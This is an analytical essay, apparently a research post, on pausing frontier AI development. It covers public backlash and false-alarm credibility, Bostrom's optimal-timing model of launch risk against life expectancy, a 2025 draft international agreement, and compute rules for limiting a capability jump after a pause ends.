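| The rules miss the real risks | Badly designed regulation adds paperwork and crowds out safety work; an exemption for national security pushes AI towards the military |
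| Rivals take advantage | Development moves underground or to less cooperative countries; the campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value; parties to an agreement cheat or accuse each other of cheating |
| Politics and society get worse | Some campaigners turn to extremism and attitudes polarise; AI companies close ranks against safety researchers; a recession makes people more pessimistic and hostile; enforcement makes governments more totalitarian |
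| The world faces more danger | People live longer with risks that better AI could have reduced; hardware and algorithms build up and cause explosive progress later |
| The pause never ends | A short moratorium hardens into a permanent ban |

Bostrom calls these outcomes "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities. Five of them follow from the campaign and can happen without any pause. A delay-only pause rules out the permanent ban. Bostrom also mentions that a failed campaign might do some good. For example, governments might fund more safety research as a more acceptable alternative to pausing, or start to prepare more seriously for advanced AI.

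Bostrom worries about an early pause because he expects a late one to be much more useful. He thinks the best time is when developers have a system with general human-level abilities but have not yet deployed it widely, since researchers can then test the system that matters. If the public will accept only one pause, an early one would rule out pausing at that point. Gan's model favours pausing early in the takeoff period, but this doesn't really conflict with Bostrom's view, because Gan's company keeps its latest AI system in use while it waits, whereas Bostrom's developer holds the dangerous system back.

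The lesson people draw from a failed pause also depends on who paused. When a leading company uses some of its lead for extra precautions, the pause ends by itself once a competitor catches up. Bostrom thinks this kind has the fewest side effects, and the public might barely notice its failure. A government moratorium is more visible, and Bostrom expects it to last too long if it grows out of a broad movement against AI. If an international agreement collapses because one country cheated, the others will probably remember the cheating longer than anything their researchers learned.

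### What a quiet pause shows

A pause that works can look like an overreaction, because it prevents the events that would have shown the need for it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI development is seriously dangerous. If it is, a year of normal development has a 30 percent chance of causing a major incident, and if it isn't, the chance is 2 percent. After a quiet year without a pause, they should lower their estimate that the danger is real from 50 to about 42 percent. If a pause cuts the chances of an incident to 3 and 1 percent, a quiet year should lower their estimate only to about 49.5 percent.

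These numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever a pause makes incidents rare whether or not the danger is real. A pause without major incidents should hardly change anyone's mind, because it proves neither that the pause prevented a disaster nor that there was none to prevent. A major incident during the pause would be much more informative, raising the probability of real danger to 75 percent in the same example. Such an incident could still happen because most proposals leave existing models in use.

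When developers ignore a warning and nothing terrible happens for years, people have some reason to trust the warning less. How much less depends on what it predicted. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent for each new generation of models, three generations without a catastrophe should lower someone's confidence in it from 50 to 46 percent, assuming the alternative is no danger at all. If it put the chance at 50 percent per generation, confidence should fall to 11 percent. Campaigners who exaggerate the risk therefore lose far more credibility when no catastrophe follows.

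People often blame those who prepared for a disaster that never came, even when the preparation was sensible at the time, and politicians know this. A pause in 2023, when models could do little harm, would have been especially likely to draw this blame. Since the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, the danger would be harder to dismiss as imaginary.

### When researchers look for a solution and fail

Failure to solve alignment is more informative than a quiet pause. Suppose there is an even chance, before a three-year pause, that the problem is tractable, meaning that researchers could well solve it with a few years of concentrated work. If it is tractable, they have a 60 percent chance of solving it during the pause. If it isn't, they have a 5 percent chance. The overall probability of failure is

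0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.675

The first term, 0.2, is the probability that the problem is tractable and researchers fail anyway. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the problem is tractable given that they failed is 0.2/0.675, or about 30 percent.

A shorter pause is a weaker test. If the monthly chance of success stays constant in each case, the same assumptions give the following results:

| Length of the failed pause | Probability that the problem is tractable | Chance of a solution in the next three years |
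|---|---|---|
| No pause yet | 50% | 33% |
| 6 months | 46% | 31% |
| 1 year | 43% | 29% |
| 3 years | 30% | 21% |
| 6 years | 15% | 13% |

A failed six-month pause should not make anyone much more pessimistic about alignment. After a failed three-year pause, there is a case for more caution, because developers would resume work on systems that people are less likely to learn to control in time. But the case for another pause of the same kind would be weaker, since three more years of research would have about a 21 percent chance of success, down from 33 percent for the first three.

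A failed pause can therefore support opposite policies. People who think an unaligned system would almost certainly be catastrophic could conclude that the pause should continue until alignment is solved, while those who put the risk lower could conclude that waiting achieves too little. In Bostrom's models of timing, for example, very slow safety progress often favours going ahead.

The damage to advocates' credibility depends heavily on what they promised. If they had claimed that a three-year pause would give researchers a 90 percent chance of solving alignment, provided the problem was tractable, failure would lower the probability that it is tractable to about 10 percent. But many people would instead decide that the advocates had been overconfident, and would discount their next warning. Advocates who had promised only a better understanding of current models could point to whatever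 researchers had learned.

### Studies of false alarms

Tornado warnings offer some evidence about how people respond to repeated false alarms. For about three quarters of American tornado warnings, no tornado arrives where and when forecasters said it would. Researchers have tested for a "cry-wolf effect", in which these false alarms make people less likely to take shelter after later warnings.

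In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four online surveys in 2016 with 4,162 residents of 12 southeastern states. They asked how people had responded to tornado warnings and matched the answers to five years of records for each county. On average, 87 to 88 percent of the warnings in participants' counties had been false, and about 30 percent of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. Neither the actual rate of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Participants who believed that false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to protect themselves.

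An earlier survey found, unlike the later ones, that a county's actual rate of false alarms predicted how people responded to warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, questioned 804 people in counties that had received tornado warnings, within a month of each event. As in the later surveys, the actual rate did not predict how common people thought false alarms were.

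Casualty records suggest that false alarms can lead to more deaths. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, examined tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004. When an area's false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. Simmons and Sutter controlled for other influences on casualties but did not observe whether people sheltered, so their results are only indirect evidence that false alarms change behaviour.

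There is less evidence on hurricanes. Trainor and colleagues cite several studies that found no cry-wolf effect, including a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter. Hurricanes may be a closer parallel to a pause, since evacuating a coast is a much bigger burden than spending half an hour in a basement.

False alarms do make some people lose trust. A resident of the town of Carnation told Nautilus that after many false alarms from the evacuation siren, she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real before leaving. But Lim and colleagues describe research by Ripberger and others in which missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, lowered confidence in the National Weather Service. AI researchers who kept quiet to protect their reputation would therefore risk losing it if a disaster happened without their warning.

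These studies suggest that one false alarm is unlikely to destroy credibility completely, but they apply only loosely to AI. People in the American Southeast know that tornadoes are real because some occur every year. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so people could more easily conclude after a false alarm that the danger itself was imaginary. Residents also find out within hours whether a tornado came, whereas the public would never see what an AI pause had prevented. And a pause would require far greater sacrifices than taking shelter, so the people who made them would have a stronger reason to remember the false alarm.

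### After the 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter is the clearest example of a pause demand that went unheeded. The letter, which Boing Boing (2023) reprinted, asked whether people should develop minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It gave no date for their arrival. The laboratories then trained much stronger models, and no catastrophe followed. Bostrom expects people who warn of danger to lose credibility under these conditions.

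The call for a pause met distrust before there was any agreement to break. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, accepted some of the letter's concerns but pointed out that a ban on models stronger than GPT-4 would mainly hold back OpenAI. Its competitors could use the six months to catch up, and many signatories had ties to such companies. If a pause had ended with a different company in the lead, the suspicion that the signatories wanted to help OpenAI's competitors would have seemed much more credible, whatever their actual motives.

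Demands for a pause nevertheless grew over the next three years, beyond the institute's 2025 statement and the frontier employees' 2026 appeal. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres and called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The environmental group Food & Water Watch had called for such a moratorium in October 2025. One of its directors told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people dismissed the idea at first, but other groups signed on within months. By then, dozens of cities and counties and about a dozen states were considering pauses on construction.

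Incidents seem to have mattered more than any forecaster's track record. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post written after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, describes AI researchers quickly losing optimism and calls a pause or slowdown "pretty likely". Its author, who had supported a pause, became warier of one, so people who took the danger seriously did not all draw the same conclusion.

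This history is hard to reconcile with the claim that an unheeded warning makes later ones hopeless, but it doesn't show that the letter helped. AI systems became far more capable over the same years, which would probably have increased concern without any letter, and many supporters of data centre moratoriums care mainly about electricity bills, water or jobs. No pause followed the letter, and voters who had lost income to one that didn't produce an alignment solution might be much less forgiving than voters who had ignored a petition.

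### Leicht's argument against campaigning for a pause

A week after the Sanders bill, Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose the demand for a pause. Leicht, who works on international AI policy, expects the campaign to fail and leave safety advocates in a worse position. The argument starts with the campaign's political support. Sanders is on the left, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who expressed sympathy with the bill's concerns, is on the populist right. Such alliances have rarely won the 60 votes that most laws need in the Senate. Moderates who want to regulate AI without seeming hostile to technology can now easily show they are not hostile to it by condemning the pause.

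Campaigners often answer that a radical demand makes milder ones look reasonable. Leicht replies that this works only if moderates share the radicals' aims and propose gentler means. In this case, the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the whole idea within hours, using words such as "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht also expects moderates who borrow from the campaign to take its more popular concern about jobs and leave out the risk of catastrophe.

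Leicht expects a successful campaign to produce the wrong kind of pause. A safe pause needs a treaty that every important country will enforce, which could take many years. Politicians facing an election would rather pass a national moratorium first and promise the treaty later. Chips, money and researchers would then move abroad, beyond the reach of American voters. The Sanders bill would restrict chip exports to prevent this, but Leicht thinks supply chains would shift over time and other countries could pool the chips they already have.

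Leicht also sees more to lose from a disruption than most supporters of a pause, who think the present course is heading for disaster. Leicht thinks the world has been lucky because progress depends on huge data centres that governments can see, several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. A new AI industry that formed after a pause might have none of these features. Instead of a pause, Leicht would begin with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build up independent auditing, and finally pass narrow laws to fix the problems auditors find.

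Critics of Leicht answer that a pause is meant to gain time, not to restart AI development under random conditions. They also doubt that safety advocates would have enough influence to make a pause popular but too little to affect its design. They argue that opposition to AI is forming anyway, and that safety advocates can do more to shape it from inside. They consider Leicht's alternative incomplete too, because if auditors concluded that a system was too dangerous to build, somebody would need the power to stop it.

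Leicht accepts that a movement against AI will exist either way, but still thinks safety advocates could have just enough influence to damage their own cause. That seems possible, since it is easier to become associated with an unpopular bill than to add an international treaty to it. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (August 2026) gives this view some support. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was leading the data centre bill in the House, but her chief of staff would not comment on Sanders's idea of halting the technology itself. Ro Khanna, another likely 2028 candidate, supported a pause on construction in three states.

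Leicht's claim that no moderate version exists has held up less well. Since September 2026, Amodei and others have called for slower progress while rejecting a halt, which is close to the moderate proposal Leicht could not find in March. But these calls came mainly from the industry, after serious incidents, so the radical campaign may have done little to prompt them. Leicht's argument is strongest against a national moratorium that a broad coalition passes in a hurry, and much weaker against a pause that the leading countries negotiate or one that a company announces for a stated safety reason.

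### Practice and precedent

A first pause might also make a second one easier. People disagreed about this in the 2023 discussion of Byrnes's essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, which argues that halting large training runs could be counterproductive if dangerous AI comes from better algorithms. Some expected a pause to serve as practice and one policy success to lead to others. Others expected the public to remember the pause as a fuss about nothing.

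Practice would be useful because running a pause involves defining which training runs the rules cover, counting chips, inspecting data centres and deciding what to do about a suspected breach. Inspectors who have done this once can do it again faster and with fewer mistakes, provided that governments keep them on after the pause ends. Companies learn as well. OpenAI's second halt of 2026 took only days to carry out and reverse, though a company that can stop its own work at will has a much easier task than a government.

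Earlier moratoriums give the optimists some support. A partial test ban followed the failed nuclear moratorium, and a review process followed the pause on gain-of-function research, so a failed pause can leave institutions behind. But a country that cheated successfully during a pause would also know how to hide its programme next time.

How the public saw a pause would depend on what researchers had to show at the end. People might conclude that frightened experts had forced everyone to stop and found nothing, or that safety research had fallen behind and the pause let it catch up. The second account is more credible if the organisers set a goal at the start, such as a certain amount of progress in understanding how models work, and then met it. In 2023, some supporters thought such a goal would be fairly easy to meet because the field was young and had many unexplored questions. They also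 doubted that a pause could discredit concern about AI risk for long if AI kept becoming more impressive afterwards.

The reputational effect matters most when the later pause would be much more valuable than the early one. Suppose an early pause would lower the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and a later one by 20. The early pause is a net loss if it makes the later one more than 10 percentage points less likely, and its benefit doubles if it makes the later one 10 points more likely. A loss of more than 10 points is easy to imagine after a costly pause whose advocates had promised a solution. It is less likely after a short pause with modest aims, because people would have less to resent and the organisers could more easily show that they had kept their word.

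## What the delay costs and gains apart from alignment

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would eventually prevent most such deaths, a pause that delayed it by a year could lead to tens of millions more deaths, even if the danger from AI stayed the same. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* weighs these deaths against the risk of launching a superintelligent system. It counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

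Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table, but will probably die within months without the operation. Bostrom rejects other writers' comparison to Russian roulette because the alternative to building superintelligence isn't safe either. Waiting makes sense if a better surgeon may become available, but the disease continues in the meantime. A pause in which researchers learn nothing is like waiting and then going to the same surgeon.

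In the model, the average person alive today has 40 years left without superintelligence. After a successful launch, better medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But nobody knows whether medicine can stop ageing, and the model's results depend heavily on whether it can. If a successful launch added only 20 years to life expectancy, launching at once would be better than never launching only if the risk of failure was below 33 percent, instead of 97 percent.

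### When waiting does not change the odds

Let p be the probability that a launch kills everyone. The average person can expect N = 40 more years if nobody ever launches, and L = (1 − p) × 1,400 if somebody launches today. If the launch comes t years later and p has not changed, Bostrom's formula for expected remaining years simplifies to

E(t) = N + e^(−t/40) × (L − N)

The exponential factor is the share of people who live to see the launch. This share falls as the wait gets longer, so the result moves from L towards N. If waiting does not change the odds, every delay shortens life expectancy when L is larger than N, and it is best to launch at once. When L is smaller, every delay lengthens life expectancy, and it is best never to launch.

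Suppose the risk is 95 percent. An immediate launch gives 0.05 × 1,400 = 70 expected years of life. If the launch comes in ten years, the average person lives 8.8 years during the wait, and the 78 percent still alive at launch can expect 70 more. The total is 8.8 + 0.78 × 70, or about 63 years.

| Risk at launch | Launch now | Launch in 10 years | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 700 years | 554 years | 40 years |
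| 95% | 70 years | 63 years | 40 years |
| 99% | 14 years | 20 years | 40 years |

L and N are equal at a risk of 97.1 percent, where the best choice switches from launching immediately to never launching. In Bostrom's table of best waiting times, the row with no safety progress therefore shows an immediate launch at every listed risk up to 95 percent and no launch at 99 percent. Anyone who judges by this measure and expects no safety progress during a pause has no reason to prefer a temporary one, because whenever a pause is better than launching immediately, a permanent ban is better still.

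The switch comes much earlier for people who care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3 percent, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as a year today. The 1,400 years after a successful launch are then worth only 32.6 of today's years, while the 40 years without one are worth 18.2. Launching is better only if 1 − p is above 18.2/32.6, which means a risk below 44 percent. This is why Bostrom's table for that rate gives an immediate launch at 20 percent and "never" from 50 percent up. The same calculation gives these thresholds for other assumptions:

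| Discount rate | Quality of life after a successful launch | Risk above which it is best never to launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same as today | 97% |
| 1.5% | Same as today | 61% |
| 3% | Same as today | 44% |
| 5% | Same as today | 32% |
| 3% | Twice as good | 72% |
| 3% | Ten times as good | 94% |

At the 75 percent risk in the AI Futures Project's example, a delay that brings no safety progress is harmful if future years are not discounted. It is beneficial at a 3 percent discount rate, but not if life after the launch would be much better than life today. The answer depends on how much people value years they would live centuries from now, and evidence about AI cannot settle that.

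### Years lived before a possible catastrophe

The rule also assumes that every extra year of life is worth as much as the one before. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Bostrom tests a risk-averse version in which additional years count for less and less. It uses a 3 percent discount rate and assumes life after the launch is twice as good as today. If the risk is 50 percent and safety research lowers it by a thousandth each year, the best wait is 1.9 years. Without the risk aversion, launching at once would be best.

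People gain from such a wait because they are sure of nearly two more years of life before a launch that may kill them. Bostrom's table still lists an immediate launch if safety research makes no progress, but the underlying formula gives a wait of about 1.7 years in that case too. For risk-averse people, a short pause without safety progress can therefore be better than both an immediate launch and a permanent ban.

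### What a year of delay must achieve

A real pause would probably lower the risk at least slightly. Without discounting or risk aversion, Bostrom's formula shows how much it must achieve to make up for one year's delay:

| Risk without the delay | Effect on life expectancy if the risk stays the same | Fall in risk that makes up for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.9 years lost | 2.3 points |
| 20% | 26.7 years lost | 2.0 points |
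| 50% | 16.3 years lost | 1.2 points |
| 75% | 7.7 years lost | 0.6 points |
| 99% | 0.6 years gained | None needed |

At 75 percent, for instance, the average person lives about one year during the delay, but 2.5 percent of people die before a launch that would have given them an expected 350 years. Averaged over the whole population, their deaths reduce expected life by 8.6 years per person. The losses in the table are large because the model assumes that everyone who survives until a successful launch lives much longer.

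The reductions in risk needed to justify a pause are fairly small. In Gan's model, even an early 12-month pause from which researchers learn nothing lowers the risk by nearly five percentage points from 75 percent, if faster progress is no more dangerous. Catch-up also reduces the harm from the delay, because superintelligence then arrives only about five months late.

But Gan's risk is that of losing control over AI, while Bostrom's is the probability of extinction or, more generally, the expected share of people killed. If only half of all losses of control killed everyone, a 75 percent risk in Gan's sense would be 37.5 percent in Bostrom's, and the same pause would have to prevent more losses of control to be worthwhile.

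### Who would want to wait

Older and younger people have conflicting interests in when to launch, which averages obscure. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. If the yearly risk of death is constant, as in his model, someone with 8 expected years left has a 12 percent chance of dying during a one-year delay, compared with less than 2 percent for someone with 60. At a 3 percent discount rate, the older person should accept a launch risk of up to 80 percent, and the younger person up to 34 percent.

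Giving priority to people who are worse off therefore usually favours an earlier launch. It would favour a later one if life beyond about 70 added little value, since most old people would then have little more to gain. Bostrom rejects that premise, partly because old age would no longer mean illness and decline. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

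Critics doubt that such calculations represent what people want. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to launching at a 95 percent risk and expects most people to refuse even a 1 percent chance of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. Bostrom's formula can be used to work out what would lengthen people's lives, but not who may take the risk on their behalf. A pause would give people time to decide whether to accept that risk, which could be valuable even if researchers made no progress on alignment.

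### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and therefore the value of preventing extinction for its own sake. Replying to a commenter on the forum version, he declines to defend the person-affecting view as correct and suggests that it may be one part of a more plausible mixture of views. Another commenter objects that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality.

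The verdict changes greatly for someone who gives most of the weight to future people. If humanity could last a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* describes the usual argument for delay in these terms, with postponed medical breakthroughs treated as negligible. The essay casts doubt on whether this argument is utilitarian. For example, a utilitarian who also counted the welfare of AI systems might not regard a world without humans as a complete loss.

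This enormous weight on the future does little for a pause that leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose that something other than AI has a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, and that a successful launch would remove this danger. A one-year delay then lowers the chance of a long future by a thousandth of its value. Never launching would be worse still, since civilisation would almost certainly end sooner or later. Launching would therefore be better than never launching even at a 99 percent risk, the reverse of the result for people now alive. (If people could remove the other dangers without superintelligence, a permanent ban would be the better choice at that level of risk.)

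On this view, however, waiting a year loses very little. If the risk at launch is 20 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by 0.08 percentage points, whereas it would have to lower it by 2.0 points to benefit people now alive. The second threshold is about 25 times higher because 2.5 percent of individuals die in a year, while civilisation has only a 0.1 percent chance of ending. Anyone who cares mostly about future generations should therefore accept almost any pause that teaches researchers something about safety.

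In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might forgo AI that can replace all human labour unless the risk could be eliminated. The result reverses only if greater wealth can improve people's wellbeing without limit, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

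The conclusions differ from Bostrom's largely because the benefits are different. Extra income is worth less as people get richer, but extra years of healthy life may keep much of their value. *The AI Dilemma* (2024) explains a related model by the economist Charles Jones, in which society chooses how long to run an AI that brings unusually fast growth and a yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom reports that the acceptable total risk in Jones's work rises greatly if the AI also reduces mortality. How much people lose from a delay therefore depends more on how much longer AI would let them live than on how rich it would make them.

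### Medicine and services that arrive late

Some of the benefits would arrive even during a pause, through existing models and research with specialised medical AI. Bostrom also doubts that AI just short of general human ability would quickly reduce deaths, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach people worldwide. But if cures reached patients ten years after a launch, launching a year later would still delay them by a year, unless trials or production were the bottleneck and could go ahead in the meantime.

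Medical progress from other sources would make waiting much less harmful. Bostrom gives the example of a breakthrough that slows age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying first than they now face over ten years. If the breakthrough came during a pause, the pause would do much less harm than its planners had expected, and more time for safety research might become worthwhile.

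The loss of ordinary AI services is easier to estimate. In Gan's model, the monthly value of these services is proportional to the square root of the compute that serves customers, multiplied by a measure of quality. If a company gave customers all its compute during a pause, instead of the usual 45 percent, its services would at first be worth about 1.5 times as much. Customers would lose out only later, because the pause would delay better models.

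Customers lose more if the company devotes its compute to safety research. In Gan's scenario, the policy of this kind with the smallest loss is for the company to do only safety research for 7.5 months and then follow its original path. Customers then lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years' services. Under a more cautious policy that puts all spare compute into safety research, they lose 13 percent over five years and receive nothing in the first two. These losses seem small compared with a large fall in the risk of catastrophe, but they could be hard on businesses that depend on the service. Gan also does not include the value of longer lives.

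### Other dangers and time to adapt

During a pause, people also remain exposed to dangers that better AI might have reduced, such as pandemics and war, and to the continuing risk from existing models. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply just before superintelligence, they are more likely to rise than fall, because AI could help people make biological weapons or swarms of autonomous drones. In one of the paper's scenarios, with an initial risk of 20 percent, doubling the death rate before launch shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

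This counts against a pause only if the next generation of AI would protect people more than it endangered them. It might find vaccines and fix insecure software, but attackers could use it too, and defenders need time to distribute vaccines and install software fixes. During a pause on frontier models, governments could still use existing AI to improve disease surveillance and computer security.

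Time to adapt could be one of the larger benefits of a pause. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push companies into handing decisions to AI, because those that keep slower humans in charge would lose business. They also expect downward pressure on wages once machines can fully replace workers. Governments could use a pause to choose which decisions must stay with people and how to support those who lose their jobs.

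In Bostrom's model, with no discounting and a 20 percent risk, a one-year delay is worthwhile if the extra preparation makes life after a successful launch about 2.4 percent better. That improvement is small, but it would have to last for centuries. Better tax rules or job schemes would matter less if a superintelligent system soon changed the economy again, whereas a lasting decision about who controls such systems could easily be worth more. Governments might also waste the time, since politicians often act only once a problem is visible.

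A pause can also weaken preparation, because people learn to live with AI partly by using it. Bostrom worries that the world would lose the chance to learn from weaker systems before meeting much stronger ones. During a pause, schools, courts and companies would have longer to adjust to today's models, which many of them have barely begun to use, but they would get no experience with the next generations. If developers then caught up quickly, several generations could arrive before anyone had adjusted to the first. A year spent working out who is liable when an AI agent causes damage would still be useful then, but learning how one particular model behaves might not be.

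## Rules for the pause and its end that limit a jump

How suddenly capability rises after a pause depends partly on what developers are allowed to do during it. A ban on large training runs lets chips and methods accumulate. Stricter rules let less accumulate, but inspectors have to check more.

The table shows estimated effective compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use them) after a three-year pause. The estimates use the earlier yearly growth rates of 2.5-fold for chips and threefold for efficiency. The figures that include efficiency gains are probably too high, because a pause would slow some research.

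| What the rule stops | What still accumulates | Effective compute after three years | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a cap | Chips, methods, training data | About 400× | The size of each training run |
| All capability research | Chips | About 16× | That no experiment serves to improve models |
| Every use of compute except serving customers | Chips, cheaper ways to run models, data prepared in advance | 16× or somewhat more | That the customers are real and independent |
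| Growth in the stock of chips | Methods, designs for better chips | About 27× | Factories, shipments and data centres |
| Capability research and growth in chips | Very little | About 1× | Research, factories and data centres |

### Gaps in the serve-customers rule

The AI Futures Project points out two gaps in its stopgap rule that companies must spend all their compute on outside customers. Companies might generate training data before the rule takes effect and save it for later. Their engineers could also keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. That would help customers during the pause, but it would probably also make later training more efficient, since reinforcement learning requires running a model to produce huge numbers of attempts at a task.

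Companies could also use their customers to get around the rule. An outside firm could buy access to a model, use it to produce training data and sell that data to the model's developer, or the developer could train on records of customers' conversations. The group would therefore make companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. These agreements would have to outlast the pause, or an outside firm could deliver three years of data on the day the pause ended.

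The group's next step after a full pause is a looser rule, under which companies give at least 70 percent of their compute to customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Companies must publish the code and results of their safety research, which discourages them from disguising capability research as safety work, since they would be funding advances that every competitor could use. The group assumes that the safety research would still help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, making 10 percent in all. In Gan's model, cutting the research share from 50 to 10 percent slows research by a little more than half. Companies would then use some of their new chips and methods along the way, leaving less for a sudden catch-up.

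### The draft agreement of 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that is the most detailed attempt to restrict both compute and research. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. The ban is strict enough to cover a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored site. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to complete a run of 10^22 operations and four years to complete one of 10^24.

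These limits alone would not stop progress in methods, as all 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed less than 10^24 operations. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for this one:

- As methods improve, inspectors have to find ever smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary consumer computers would matter.
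- A single discovery can bring years of progress without warning. The Transformer, by one estimate, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.
- An approach other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could look for it by interviewing them, protecting whistleblowers and using intelligence services. Inspectors would also allow only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, so an unfamiliar method in one would be evidence of banned research.

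The draft agreement lets existing chips keep running existing models, so anyone who broke it would have a large stock of chips to use. Scher and colleagues accept that a country could then advance its AI quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more if the coalition had dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. They chose the milder rule to preserve the benefits of today's AI, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to stop a violator.

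The restrictions are meant to last, possibly for decades, until alignment research has succeeded for several years and experts agree that its methods work. If the pause ended without an alignment solution, the agreement would therefore have failed. This might happen, according to Scher and colleagues, if leaders suspected a secret programme elsewhere and had to weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

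### Resuming with an eighth of the compute

If a pause ends in an orderly way, the regulator can limit how much of the accumulated compute goes into capability research. Gan shows what limit would prevent any catch-up. A company that starts τ months late will repeat its original path if it has the same research compute at each stage as it would have had originally:

x_0 × e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x_0 × K(u)

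Here x_0 is the original research share, K is total compute, G is its monthly growth rate and u is the number of months since the company began or resumed development. Gan calls this the replay identity. Multiplying by e^(−Gτ) reduces the research share by the same factor by which total compute grew during the delay.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips when the pause begins and uses half of them for capability research. When the pause ends a year later, it has 400,000. If it may use only 12.5 percent of them for capability research, it again has 50,000 chips for that research, and it reaches every milestone exactly 12 months later than it would have without the pause. Without this limit, it would finish the takeoff period only 5.2 months late. If its compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead, the share that kept it at 50,000 research chips would be 20 percent after a one-year pause and 3.2 percent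 after three years.

A regulator might prefer to raise the share in steps. The results below come from applying Gan's equations to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with compute doubling every six months.

| Share of compute for capability research after the pause | End of the takeoff period | Time in the upper half of the capability range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent at once | Month 23.2 | 2.1 months |
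| 12.5 percent for six months, 25 percent for six months, then 50 percent | Month 26.4 | 1.7 months |
| 50 percent up to the midpoint, then 12.5 percent | Month 25.1 | 4.0 months |
| 12.5 percent throughout | Month 30.0 | 2.9 months |

Raising the share gradually delays the end by about three months compared with lifting the limit at once, but it makes the last and most dangerous stretch faster. The company regains its full share just as it approaches that stretch, when it has even more chips. Tightening the limit at the midpoint leaves more than twice as much time for that stretch and still ends the takeoff period earlier. The AI Futures Project also wants most of the extra time to come late, when stronger models can help with alignment. This helps only if the safety work during those months removes more danger than the extra exposure adds.

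A company can get around a percentage limit by buying more chips. If it buys four times as many, it can do as much research with 12.5 percent of them as it used to do with 50 percent. Gan acknowledges that companies might do this to regain speed. Regulators could prevent it by limiting the number of research chips instead. In the example, the limit would start at 50,000 chips and double every six months. Regulators would have to start lower if researchers had found better methods during the pause. If those methods tripled what each research chip could achieve, the equivalent starting share would be about 4 percent rather than 12.5.

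### When a pause collapses

Someone has to enforce such a limit on every company, since a company that kept to 12.5 percent while a competitor used 50 would soon fall behind. The AI Futures Project assumes that the US government would enforce it through auditors with nearly the same access as employees, though it thinks an agreement between companies or action by individual states might be enough for some rules. Lifland supports Amodei's proposal to require companies to admit such auditors. An international pause would need inspectors that rival governments trust.

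These rules work only if the authority behind the pause outlasts it. If a legislature repeals the law because voters are tired of it, the auditors probably lose their access too. If one country leaves an agreement to race ahead, the others have little reason to keep limiting their own companies. Those companies may then put a much larger share of their compute into capability research than they did before the pause. In Gan's model, a company that resumed after a year and put all its compute into capability research would finish the takeoff period in 8.6 months, compared with 11.2 months at its usual share and 18 months under the replay limit.

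Rules for an orderly restart therefore do little about a collapse of the pause, the ending critics fear most. To make a collapse less dangerous, governments would have to limit what accumulates during the pause or arrange for developers to lose it when the pause fails.

### Plan A and its unused compute

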